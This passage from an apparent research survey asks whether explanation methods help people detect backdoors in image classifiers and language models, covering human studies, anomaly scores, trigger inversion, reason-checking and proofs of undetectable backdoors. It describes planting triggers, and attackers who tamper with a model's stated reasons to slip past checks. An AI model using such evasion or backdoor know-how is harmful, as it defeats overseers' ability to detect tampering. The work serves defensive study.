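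This is a poor result, since the methods were given a photograph with the trigger in it. But the automated score may be too harsh. A heat map that highlighted only the emoji's eyes and mouth would match its full outline poorly, though a person might recognise the emoji at once.

The researchers then tested methods that generate new pictures. For each backdoor, each method produced 100 pictures designed to push the network towards the attacker's chosen category, and the researchers kept the ten that did this best. They divided 1,000 people into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw pictures from one method, and the tenth saw pictures from all nine. For each backdoor, people chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time.

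| Method | How it produces pictures | How well people did |
|---|---|---|
| TABOR | Searches for a compact pattern that sets off the chosen category | Among the worst |
| Fourier feature visualisation, in two versions | Builds an image from wave patterns until chosen neurons respond strongly | Among the worst |
| CPPN feature visualisation of the output neuron | Uses a small network to draw an image that the category's output neuron responds to | Among the best |
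| CPPN feature visualisation of inner neurons | Does the same for neurons inside the network | Worse than with the output neuron |
| Adversarial patches | Adjusts the pixels of a patch until it changes the network's answer | In between |
| Robust feature-level adversaries, in two versions | Adjusts an image generator until its patches change the answer | Among the best |
| SNAFUE | Searches real photographs for ones that affect the network like a synthetic patch | Among the best |

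No single method let people identify the triggers more than half the time. People who saw pictures from all the methods did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. None of the methods worked for the visual styles. Pictures of inner neurons may have been less useful because a network usually recognises a trigger through many neurons together and many of the pictures showed unrelated features.

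Even 50% overstates how many people recognised a trigger, since some would have guessed correctly. If a share k of people recognise it and the rest guess evenly among eight options, the share of correct answers is k + (1 − k)/8, which equals 0.5 when k ≈ 0.43. So with the best method, at most about 43% of people recognised the trigger, which happens to be close to the 0.4 in the stop-sign example.

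Real users would probably do worse, because they would have no list of options and nobody would have told them that there was a trigger to find. Casper and colleagues also point out that planting a backdoor tends to create a strong link between the trigger and the network's answer, which may make the backdoor much easier to find than a naturally occurring fault. Because every question concerned a backdoor, the experiment could not measure how often people would see a trigger in pictures from an untampered network.

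To use the methods, an analyst also had to know which category the attacker had chosen. Otherwise, the analyst would have to repeat the process for all 1,000 categories and look through 10,000 pictures. If the trigger worked on only one category of photograph, as the green star did on wallets, the analyst would have to check 999,000 pairs of categories.

Casper and colleagues turned their test into a public competition, held in 2024 and described in *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition*. The entries set a new record on the test, but helping people identify backdoors reliably was still difficult.

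### Verifying instead of recognising

People have been more successful when asked to question individual features. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) describes an experiment with a text classifier whose training data contained many accidental cues. Online workers looked at explanations of ten predictions, which scored the importance of each word, and marked words that should not have mattered. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. They did this three times, and the classifier performed better on new texts after every round.

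These workers had an easier job than someone looking for a backdoor, because the cues appeared in ordinary texts and they had instructions to look for irrelevant words. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report that a tool that shows people what a whole model has learned worked better for correcting gender bias in a detector of abusive language than for correcting less obvious faults.

The computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that an explanation improves a person's decision only if it lets the person verify the model's answer, which may account for some of these differences. For example, a model that says 91 is not a prime number can give the factors 7 and 13, and anyone can multiply them. A heat map shows which parts of an image affected the answer, but not whether the answer is right.

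Jabbour's results fit the argument well. A clinician can't use a heat map that highlights bones to check whether the patient has pneumonia, and so still has to read the X-ray. The oracle maps fit the argument too, because they indicated which model was right without giving a reason anyone could check. By contrast, the online workers could judge for themselves whether a word was related to the topic of a text.

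The dog classifier fits less well. People who can recognise the breeds can verify each answer without an explanation, but correct answers don't show that a model is safe to deploy. Heat maps and concept scores made people somewhat less willing to recommend the faulty model, so an explanation can apparently raise some doubt about a model even when it doesn't help people verify a particular answer.

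Someone looking for tampering has to verify that the model responds to a particular feature. The card in the experiment by Han and colleagues helped doctors verify answers, but that is also not enough to find tampering.

A heat map can suggest that a feature affects a model's answers, and new inputs can test this. If the heat map of a stop sign highlights a sticker, an analyst can add the same sticker to 100 other stop signs and count how many the model now classifies as speed-limit signs. This test would resolve the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found, where the heat maps of sound models highlighted a tag that the models did not rely on. Adding the tag to more images changed the faulty models' answers more than 85% of the time and the sound models' answers less than 10% of the time.

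Testing candidate triggers would also make weak explanations more useful, because an analyst would only need to include the right trigger among the candidates, not recognise it. Suppose the synthesised pictures narrowed the possible triggers to the eight options in Casper and colleagues' survey. The analyst could paste each option into 100 photographs and run the network on all 800. It would classify about 96 of the 100 photographs containing the smiley emoji as bullfrogs.

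## Tests of explanation methods on deliberately altered classifiers

The stop-sign example used a made-up probability of 0.1 that the explanation shows signs of the tampering. To study this without human readers, researchers can alter a model on purpose, generate explanations of it, and have a program check whether the explanations look unusual or highlight the trigger.

The results depend on what the investigator wants to find out, because a method can be good at one task and useless for another. A customer who has just received the stop-sign model wants to know whether anyone has altered it. An operator whose cars photograph thousands of signs a day wants to know which photographs trigger the backdoor. An engineer who already has one of those photographs wants to know which part of it caused the wrong answer.

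### Twenty-four altered models

Denain and Steinhardt tested five explanation methods on the customer's task and the operator's task. They trained 12 untampered reference models, all copies of a standard image classifier with the same settings but different random starting points. They also assembled 24 altered versions of the same classifier.

| Alteration | Number of models | Effect on accuracy with ordinary photographs |
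|---|---|---|
| Training on photographs with added noise | 3 | Large drop |
| Training on photographs adjusted to fool the model | 6 | Noticeable drop in most |
| Training on photographs with changed textures | 1 | Large drop |
| A backdoor | 6 | Drop of one percentage point at most |
| A class number printed in the corner of some training photographs | 4 | Large drop if all photographs had it, otherwise small |
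| Removing every photograph of one class | 3 | Negligible overall, but the model never recognises that class |
| Blurring faces in the training photographs | 1 | Drop of less than one percentage point |

An ordinary accuracy test would expose most of the ten models in the first three rows, so explanations would be most useful for the other 14.

Four of the five methods draw heat maps. Guided backpropagation traces the model's prediction back to the pixels and keeps only the positive signals. Integrated gradients adds up how the prediction changes as a blank image gradually turns into the photograph. Grad-CAM marks broad regions using the network's last image-processing layer, and guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map. The fifth method, Caricatures, generates a new image that exaggerates what one layer of the network responds to in the photograph.

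### Working out an anomaly score

For each photograph, Denain and Steinhardt compared the suspect model's explanation, z, with the explanations from the n reference models, z₁ to zₙ. They measured the distance d between two explanations with software that approximates how different two images look to people. The anomaly score is:

A = [(1/n) × Σ d(z, zᵢ)] / [(2/(n(n − 1))) × Σ d(zᵢ, zⱼ)]

The score is the suspect model's average distance from the reference models, divided by the average distance between all pairs of reference models. A score well above 1 means that the suspect's explanation differs from the others by more than random variation in training would normally produce.

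Suppose three reference models produce heat maps of a stop sign that differ from one another by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, an average of 0.3. If the suspect model's heat map differs from theirs by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, an average of 0.5, its anomaly score is 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67.

The researchers averaged each model's scores over 50 ordinary photographs and counted a model as detected if its average was higher than every reference model's. In the example, the reference models' average distances from each other are 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, which correspond to scores of 0.83, 1.00 and 1.17. The suspect's score is higher than all three, so the method would detect it.

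This rule produces some false alarms. A thirteenth clean model trained in the same way would have roughly a one-in-13 chance of scoring higher than the other 12. If 13 of every 1,300 models on the market had backdoors, a method that caught all 13 would also flag about 99 of the 1,287 clean ones.

### Which alterations the methods detected

The table shows how many altered models each method detected from explanations of ordinary photographs. The first results column combines the ten models in the first three rows of the previous table.

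| Method | Obvious alterations (10) | Backdoors (6) | Printed class number (4) | Missing class (3) | Blurred faces (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Caricatures detected all six backdoored models, and integrated gradients detected only one. When the fault was a spurious cue, the printed class number, integrated gradients detected all four models and Caricatures detected one. An auditor who didn't know what kind of fault to expect would therefore not know which method to use. None of the five methods detected a model trained without images of backpacks, academic gowns or Welsh springer spaniels.

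Some of these figures depend on how the researchers measured distance. When they repeated the test with two other versions of the software, Caricatures detected five of the backdoored models with one version and six with the other, while guided backpropagation detected one and five. With one of these versions, two methods each detected one of the three models with a missing class.

Denain and Steinhardt designed the test to be easy, so a failure is more informative than a success. Their reference models differed only in their random starting points, whereas models from different suppliers also differ in design and training. In half of the backdoored models, poisoned photographs made up 30% to 50% of the training data. Casper and colleagues altered only one in 3,000 photographs for some of their backdoors, and such a small change might leave fewer traces in the explanations of ordinary photographs.

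### Ranking the photographs that set off a fault

For the operator's task, the researchers took 40 ordinary photographs and 40 on which the altered model behaves abnormally, such as photographs with the trigger added. They tested whether the second group had higher anomaly scores, using AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen photograph from that group scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%, and with so few photographs, anything from 40% to 60% could be due to chance.

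| Method | Backdoors | Printed class number | Missing class | Blurred faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 100% | 69–80% | 43–69% | 87% |
| Integrated gradients | 94–99% | 42–85% | 46–61% | 85% |
| Grad-CAM | 95–99% | 53–55% | 58–81% | 76% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 96–100% | 51–70% | 40–74% | 79% |
| Caricatures, by layer | 37–93% | 39–77% | 32–67% | 28–82% |

All four kinds of heat map were nearly perfect at picking out photographs with a trigger, including integrated gradients, which had missed five of the six backdoored models. The two results are compatible because the tests used different photographs. On an ordinary photograph, the backdoored model relies on the same features as a clean model, so their heat maps are similar. When the trigger is present, the backdoored model's answer depends on it, while the clean models still rely on the main object, so the heat maps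 differ.

Caricatures had the opposite pattern, probably because they show what a whole layer responds to. Poisoning a large share of the training data may change many of a network's general features, and therefore its response even to ordinary photographs. The results for individual layers fit this explanation. Caricatures of one middle layer detected five of the six backdoored models from ordinary photographs but ranked triggered photographs no better than chance. Caricatures of the layer nearest the output detected none of the models but ranked triggered photographs correctly 69% to 93% of the time.

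The nearly perfect heat maps are less useful in practice than they sound, because the researchers had to supply both the triggered photographs and 12 clean models for the same task. Someone who had those models could use one of them instead of the backdoored model. They could also find the triggered photographs without explanations, by looking for images that the clean models classify as "stop sign" and the backdoored model classifies as "speed limit".

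A method with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms when triggers are rare. A test with 40 photographs of each kind can't show whether a method is accurate enough to avoid this.

### Locating the trigger in a photograph

An anomaly score can show that a heat map is unusual, but the engineer needs the heat map to mark the trigger. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, tested whether seven attribution methods could do this. They planted backdoors in 36 image classifiers of three designs. Half of the classifiers had one trigger, a grey square 20 to 60 pixels wide. The other half had eight triggers each, which differed in colour, shape or texture, and each trigger caused a different wrong answer.

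The researchers drew a box around the area that each heat map highlighted and compared it with the trigger's true position. The score was the area where the two overlapped divided by the total area that either covered. For example, if the trigger is a 40-pixel square and the box is the same size but 20 pixels too far left, the overlap is 800 pixels and the total area is 2,400, so the score is 0.33. They also replaced the contents of the box with the same part of the original photograph and checked whether the model then gave the right answer.

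No method was best for every model. With a 60-pixel square in the corner of the photograph, the seven methods' scores for overlap between the highlighted area and the square ranged from 0.22 to 0.54 on one classifier. Replacing the highlighted area restored the right answer in only 24% to 64% of photographs. In one example, the heat map for a photograph of a harvester highlighted some hay instead of the bright yellow square in the corner.

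Lin and colleagues conclude that six of the seven methods failed to highlight the whole trigger. The exception was LIME, which covers up different parts of a photograph and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. On the classifiers with eight triggers, replacing the area that LIME highlighted restored the right answer in 75% to 100% of photographs, but its overlap scores were only 0.13 to 0.70. The highlighted area therefore probably included much more than the trigger. Replacing such an area removes the trigger, but seeing it highlighted might not help a person recognise the trigger.

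Denain and Steinhardt suggest that heat maps did worse in this experiment because its backdoors were more sophisticated. But many of the triggers were plain squares, so the difference between the tasks may matter more. A heat map that highlights hay instead of the harvester looks very different from a clean model's heat map, so it would count as a success in the experiment that used anomaly scores, but as a failure in the other.

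Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) argue in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* that the earlier test did not ensure that the trigger alone caused the wrong answer, and that comparing areas is too crude. Their benchmark measures what share of the trigger's pixels are among those the heat map ranks highest. If a trigger has 100 pixels and 60 of them are among the 100 highest-ranked, the score is 0.6.

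They also found that software can draw noticeably different heat maps from the same scores, depending on whether it treats strongly negative scores as important or ignores them. A display setting could therefore determine whether a customer sees the sticker highlighted. The benchmark leaves out LIME and occlusion because they require a lot of computation and there are doubts about their reliability. Yet LIME did best at restoring the right answer in Lin and colleagues' test, and occlusion was the only method that consistently beat an edge detector in Casper and colleagues' experiments.

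Some triggers have no specific location that a heat map could mark. The benchmark by Yang and colleagues includes invisible triggers that differ for every photograph. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses seven kinds of image backdoor, including some that warp the photograph slightly or blend a pattern into it. An accurate heat map for triggers like these might faintly highlight the whole image, with nothing a reader could recognise.

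### Searching for the trigger without an example

Customers seldom have a photograph that contains the trigger, so much of the research on detecting backdoors tries to do without one. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and government and laboratory testers evaluated them on models with hidden backdoors.

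Two approaches stood out. One looks for statistical irregularities in a model's weights without running the model. Like the anomaly score, it works best on small models when the investigator has a set of reference models, and it is much less effective on large models. The other, trigger inversion, works backwards from the model to find an input pattern that sets off the backdoor. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models became larger, although it takes a lot of computing power.

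Trigger inversion synthesises patterns, much as the methods in the experiment by Casper and colleagues synthesised pictures for people to interpret. But a program tests each pattern, so nobody has to recognise it.

Finding a pattern that causes a model to misclassify inputs does not prove that someone tampered with it. Reese and colleagues found that untampered models often develop similar weaknesses by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that an attacker could exploit these too. They also report that techniques that work for images often fail for text. They know of no way to remove a backdoor with certainty, and they consider traditional detection methods obsolete for the largest language models because these accept too many possible inputs to search.

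### Tracing an answer to planted training data

An investigator who has the training data and an input containing the trigger can also rank the training examples by their influence on the classifier's answer. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) tested several methods of doing this on a classifier of small photographs. The researchers added a tiny black-and-white grid to 1% of the training images and mislabeled those images. Given a new photograph with the grid, the best method retrieved the altered images almost perfectly.

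*Daunce* (2025) reports similar results for language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini. When a query triggered the backdoor, the method's highest-ranked training examples consistently included planted ones. The evidence is a random sample of queries and their top examples, which makes it harder to estimate how often the method fails.

### Stated reasons that do not match the text

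A language model used as a classifier can state a reason for each label. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) uses these reasons to detect texts containing a trigger as they arrive. The investigator only needs to be able to send texts to the model and have a small set of texts known to be free of triggers. The method doesn't require reference models, training data or examples of the trigger.

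The method, called Groundedness Drift, asks the model for a label and a one-sentence summary of its reason. A separate program then checks how closely the summary matches the original text. It calculates:

D = 1 − max(G₁, G₂)

G₁ is the share of the summary's meaningful words that also appear in the text. G₂ measures how similar the summary is to the clause it most resembles, giving more weight to distinctive words. The program uses the larger of the two, so a high D means the summary matches the text poorly by both measures.

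Suppose a film review reads, "The plot is dull and the acting wooden." An untampered model might label it negative and give the reason "dull plot and wooden acting". All four meaningful words appear in the review, so G₁ is 1 and D is 0. If the review also contained a trigger, a backdoored model might label it positive and write "a delightful, moving plot". Of the three meaningful words, only "plot" appears in the review, so G₁ is 0.33. If G₂ is 0.2, D is 0.67.

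Liu and Zou calculated D for 256 ordinary texts to decide how large it must be to raise an alarm. For each label, they set a cutoff that about 5% of ordinary texts with that label would exceed. The program flags any new text whose D is above the cutoff for its label, so that someone can review it.

The researchers tested the method on two language models of about seven billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The models classified questions, online comments, news articles and two datasets of film reviews. The researchers planted four kinds of backdoor in each model, using rare words or whole sentences as triggers and poisoning 10% of the training examples. They trained every combination three times and tested each trained model on 200 ordinary and 300 triggered texts. Before any check, at least 98.7% of the triggered texts received the label the attacker wanted. The table shows the share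 that received that label and also passed the check, as ranges across the four kinds of backdoor.

| Texts | Missed attacks, Qwen | Missed attacks, Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two datasets | 0–0.7% | 0–0.4% |
| Questions | 0% | 0% |
| Online comments | 1.3–1.9% | 1.3–1.4% |
| News articles | 1.2–50.3% | 1.0% |

The method wrongly flagged at most 3.7% of ordinary texts. Its worst result, 50.3%, was for news articles with a trigger sentence designed to blend in. The same kind of trigger caused no difficulty with Mistral, so the problem seems to be how Qwen words its reasons. Generating several reasons for each text and combining their scores improved the results for news articles but required more queries.

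The method apparently works because the attacker changed only the labels. The model learned to give the wrong answer when the trigger was present, but not to support that answer with evidence from the text. Liu and Zou also tested a method that checks whether the model's reasoning supports its answer, and it missed at least 42% of attacks in every condition. A backdoored model can give a reason that fits the wrong label. A person who reads only the label and the reason could easily accept both, and would have to compare the reason with the original text to notice the problem.

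In this experiment, a program makes that comparison every time, so habituation becomes a concern only when a text reaches a human reviewer. However, if only one text in 100,000 contained a trigger, a false-alarm rate of 3% would produce about 3,000 false alarms for each real case. The method is therefore most practical where triggers are fairly common or where an organisation already reviews many decisions.

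Groundedness Drift is also much weaker against an attacker who expects the check and tampers with the reasons as well as the labels. Liu and Zou tested this with news articles and the Qwen model. At a cutoff that flagged 10% of ordinary articles, the method missed 69% to 92% of these attacks.

The researchers then added a second stage, which prompts the model to quote its evidence. It checks whether the quotations alone lead to the same label, whether removing them changes the label, and whether separate parts of the article support the label. This reduced the share of missed attacks to 46% to 63%, but required up to 12 queries per article. Even when false alarms were allowed on 20% of ordinary articles, 43% to 51% of attacks went undetected.

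Liu and Zou acknowledge that the second stage does not close this gap, partly because it relies on the tampered model to evaluate its own evidence. They describe explanations as "useful traces, not certificates" and recommend using the checks to select cases for human review rather than to block texts automatically.

### Models built from readable parts

Most explanations describe a model that nobody designed to be readable, but some researchers build classifiers from parts that people can inspect. In a prototype network, these parts are small patches from training images, called prototypes. The network compares each prototype with every area of a new photograph and records a similarity score for the closest match. To score each class, it multiplies each similarity score by a weight and adds up the results.

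Suppose a stop-sign model of this kind has one prototype showing a piece of red edge, with a weight of 2 towards "stop", and another showing a yellow square, with a weight of 5 towards "speed limit". A stop sign with a sticker might match the edge at 0.9 and the square at 0.8. It would score 1.8 for "stop" and 4.0 for "speed limit", and the list of prototypes would show that the higher score came from the yellow square.

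The list would include the yellow square even when no sticker was visible, because the prototypes are part of the model. This is a major advantage over a heat map, since an auditor could look through the prototypes without having a triggered photograph. Checking them all could still take a long time. An early prototype network for recognising 200 bird species had ten prototypes for each species, or 2,000 in all.

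Experiments with spurious cues show that the prototypes a network learns from them can be visible. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) describes a network that learned a blue square as a prototype for the crested auklet, a seabird. Its method for correcting such networks assumes that users with enough expertise and motivation can easily spot these prototypes.

Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, tested whether people without training could find and remove prototypes that a network had learned from altered photographs. They added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species, using a different colour for each species, and trained a prototype network on them. They then asked 31 people from an online platform to remove every prototype that focused entirely on one of the squares. Participants removed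 an average of 81 prototypes each (standard deviation 45) and took an average of 34 minutes, or about 25 seconds per prototype. The corrected models were about as accurate as the original.

This result is encouraging, but the participants knew what to look for, and the coloured squares appeared in every training photograph of the affected species. It is unclear whether a network would form a separate prototype for a trigger that appeared in only a few photographs. An auditor who did not know about the squares would also have to decide which of the many prototypes looked wrong.

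That decision can be difficult even when nobody has tampered with the model. Donnelly and colleagues examined a prototype network for classifying skin lesions and found that 10 of its 21 prototypes did not focus on the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of them raised the accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%, but removing the tenth as well reduced it to 57.9%. If nearly half of an ordinary model's prototypes look suspicious, one odd prototype is weak evidence of tampering, and the owner may be unable to remove it without making the model much less accurate.

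Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, expect that a person could spot a simple backdoor in a prototype network by eye, because one of the prototypes would highlight the trigger. But they show that attackers can make explanations and readable parts look innocent. They warn that people tend to accept a prototype as sensible once they see some resemblance to the photograph.

Baniecki and Biecek consider another design, the concept bottleneck model, harder to tamper with unnoticed. It first predicts which named concepts apply to a photograph, such as "red" and "eight-sided", and uses only those to choose a label. If a sticker made such a model label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the list of concepts might have to include "round", which anyone looking at the photograph could see was false. A person can check a named concept more easily than a heat map, but Baniecki and Biecek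 argue for this advantage and did not measure it. The false concept would also appear only when the sticker was present.

Researchers can also extract readable features from an ordinary model after training, for example with a sparse autoencoder. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applied this method to language models with a backdoor that makes them continue a text in French. The researchers ranked the features by how much each contributed to the choice of French over English. In the later layers, a feature could rank high because it helped the model produce French words, even though changing it did not control the backdoor. An auditor who read only the ranking could therefore pick a feature labelled "French text" without finding what triggers the backdoor. To test whether a feature controlled the backdoor, the researchers had to switch it off or strengthen it and see whether the model's behaviour changed.

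## Mathematical limits on finding a backdoor by inspection

If one explanation method doesn't help people detect tampering, a better method might. Theoretical computer scientists have therefore studied what any method of inspecting a model could reveal. They have proved that some kinds of tampering cannot be detected by any practical inspection.

### An explanation and its reader form one test

An explanation method E is a computation that takes a model M, perhaps with some inputs or training data, and produces something like a heat map or a list. The reader R performs a second computation on that output to reach a verdict, R(E(M)). Together, E and R form a single test that takes a model and returns "clean" or "tampered".

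Computer scientists call a computation efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of its input. Doubling the input size might multiply an efficient computation's running time by eight, whereas it would square the running time of an exponential one. If the explanation method and the reader are both efficient, so is the combined test, because its running time is the sum of theirs.

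Suppose no efficient test can distinguish clean models from tampered ones. Having a person judge a model by its explanation is one such test, so it can't distinguish them either. A reader who flags 30% of tampered models will also flag about 30% of clean ones, so a flagged model is no more likely than any other to have been tampered with.

The argument applies equally to a sparse autoencoder, a team of readers or an AI agent with ten tools. It assumes that a person's judgement is no more powerful than an efficient computation, which is reasonable for someone looking at heat maps. It doesn't cover evidence from outside the inspection, such as an email from the attacker describing the backdoor.

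Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, certain kinds of model can contain a backdoor that an inspector cannot detect, even with the complete model and its training data.

### Whether the cryptographic results of 2026 change this

A cryptographic assumption is a belief that some mathematical problem has no efficient solution. If someone found an efficient solution to the problem that a backdoor's concealment depends on, an inspector might be able to use it to detect the tampering. AI systems made several advances of this general kind in late 2026.

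One of the 2022 proofs relies on the difficulty of general lattice problems, such as finding the shortest distance between points in a regular grid with hundreds of dimensions. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a much faster quantum algorithm for certain lattices with extra algebraic structure. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Now It Can Be Told* that some of these structured problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers, but that the general ones are "apparently still standing". CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, similarly reports that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and that some of its other findings strengthen the case for their security.

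Other researchers have used OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve, to attack lattice problems on ordinary computers. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) presents a derivation written by ChatGPT that extends this approach to some unstructured problems. The attack still takes only slightly less than exponential time, so it would not give an inspector an efficient test. *Beyond LWE* (2026) examines the consequences of a hypothetical quantum algorithm that breaks the unstructured problems.

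In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems, but they said the new US standards, several of which use lattices, rely on different mathematics. The 2022 result therefore appears to hold. Even a complete break of lattice problems would not affect a second proof, which relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random network.

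### A game between an attacker and a defender

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the defender an easier task. The defender receives a model and one input, and must decide whether that input triggers a backdoor. An operator who checks each photograph of a sign as it arrives has a similar task. The paper presents the task as a five-step game in which every model outputs 0 or 1.

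1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a clean model from some class of models and decides how common each input is.
2. A random draw from those inputs picks the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model from the same class. It must differ from the clean model on the trigger, and on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the clean model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger.
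5. The defender, who can examine the whole model and run it on random inputs, accepts or rejects.

The defender wins by accepting the clean model or rejecting the backdoored one, and also wins if the attacker's model breaks the rules in step 3. A defender who guesses wins half the time.

The random trigger is the least realistic assumption, since an attacker who puts stickers on stop signs chooses the sticker, but the defender needs the trigger to be random. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that an attacker who could choose the trigger could take two models that agree on nearly everything and pick an input on which they differ. Either model could then be the clean one, so the defender could only guess.

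### A lock with one code

In a simple example, the class has 1,000 models, each an electronic lock that accepts exactly one three-digit code. All codes are equally common as inputs. The attacker chooses the lock that accepts 417, and the random draw picks 902 as the trigger. To change the answer on 902, the attacker must switch to the lock that accepts 902 and rejects 417. The two locks differ on those two codes, or 0.2% of inputs. If ε is below 0.2%, the rules don't allow this switch, and the defender wins by always accepting.

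If ε is 0.2% or more, the defender can reject any lock that accepts the code that came with it. A clean lock accepts a random code one time in 1,000, so false alarms are rare. The defender misses a backdoored lock only if the random draw picked 417 as the trigger, which also happens one time in 1,000. The defender therefore wins 99.9% of the time.

The order of the steps matters even here. If the attacker could see the trigger, 902, before choosing the clean lock, they could make 902 the clean lock's code and replace that lock with one that accepts another random code. Whichever way the coin fell, the defender would receive a lock with a random code and an unrelated random input, and could do no better than guess.

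### Why a rare trigger can help the defender

For larger classes, the result depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of models is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a model for every possible combination of answers. The class of locks has a VC dimension of 1 because some locks accept 417 and others reject it, but no lock accepts both 417 and 902.

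Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing time can win with probability about 1 − c × d × ε, where d is the VC dimension and c is a constant, or can guess if that gives better odds. The defender can be nearly certain of winning only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. If the attacker can find d equally common inputs on which every combination of answers is possible, changing the answer on one of them affects only 1/d of the inputs and breaks no pattern the defender could check.

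When ε is small enough, the defender can win by relearning the model:

- The defender runs the suspect model on about 1/(5ε) random inputs. The chance that these include any input on which the backdoored and clean models differ is at most about one in five.
- From those answers alone, the defender predicts what the clean model would say about the input under suspicion.
- The defender repeats this many times with fresh inputs and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the suspect model's answer, the defender rejects.

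The proof shows that this method wins with probability at least about 1 − 15dε, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, this lower bound is about 98.5%.

Someone who looks at heat maps of random photographs will probably never see a rare trigger. In the game, however, the defender receives the trigger half the time, so rarity only restricts what the attacker can change. For a large network, the proof guarantees nothing unless the backdoor is extremely rare. ARC notes that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. With ten million parameters, the proof would guarantee the defender a 95% chance of winning only if the backdoor affected no more than one input in three billion. Networks often learn from far fewer examples than this theory requires, so the method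 might work better in practice.

### Decision trees and general circuits

The method that achieves this for every class of models takes exponential time. An efficient version exists for any class that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. For decision trees, Christiano and colleagues found a much quicker method that involves no learning.

A decision tree applies a series of yes/no tests to the input, and the results lead to a leaf that holds the model's output. If all inputs are equally common, the defender only has to count the tests on the suspect input's path and reject the input if there are too many. Each test halves the share of inputs that follow the same path, so a change that affects very few inputs has to involve a long path.

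Suppose the tree has 1,000 leaves and the backdoor may affect at most one input in 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. The trigger follows a path of k questions in the clean tree and a path of m questions in the backdoored tree. Every input with the same answers as the trigger to all these questions also gets different outputs from the two trees. Those inputs make up at least 1/2^(k+m) of the total, so k + m must be at least 40 and one of the paths must have at least 20 questions. In the clean tree, the chance that a random input takes such a long path is at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. The long path is therefore almost always in the backdoored tree, and a defender who rejects paths of 20 or more questions will be wrong at most about 0.1% of the time.

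The path through a decision tree fully explains its answer, so in this case an explanation provably reveals a trigger. Finding the trigger still requires the right input and a reader who knows that the length of the path matters more than the questions along it.

Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defender can barely do better than guessing when looking for a backdoor in general circuits of logic gates, which can express essentially the same functions as neural networks. This holds even when the circuit differs from the clean one only on the trigger and the defender is given the trigger. The proof relies on a basic cryptographic assumption and on obfuscation, a way of scrambling circuits so that no efficient test can distinguish two scrambled circuits with the same behaviour. *Praxis* (2026), a paper on a related form of encryption, describes obfuscation as possible under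 well-founded assumptions. A person reading a heat map of a stickered stop sign is one of the defenders that could fail in this way.

An analyst who looks for parts of a model that are active only on rare inputs, like the neurons that responded to the sticker in the stop-sign network, can also miss backdoors in some simpler circuits. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, of a logical formula with a backdoor on a single input. One version of the formula has a part that is almost never active. An equivalent version behaves identically, but every gate receives each possible combination of signals on at least one in eight random inputs. The analyst would have to rewrite this second version to see the rarely active part.

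### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to make it harmless. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, so results wrap around after n − 1, and that gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. Suppose n is 100 and a user wants 37 + 45. The user picks a random number, say 60, and asks the program for 37 + 60, which is 97, and 45 − 60, which is 85 modulo 100. The user then asks for 97 + 85 and gets 82, the right answer. If the errors are independent, all three answers are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating this 99 times with a new random number each time and taking the majority answer reduces the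 chance of error to about 1%. Because the user hardly ever asks for 37 + 45 directly, it makes little difference if the program answers that question wrongly.

The same approach works for a machine learning model if the correct answers follow a suitable pattern. For instance, if house prices are close to a weighted sum of the houses' features, a user can estimate the price of one house from the prices of others. The user can ask the model about random houses that each look typical, and combine the answers. An attacker who corrupted the answers for many typical houses would make the model visibly inaccurate.

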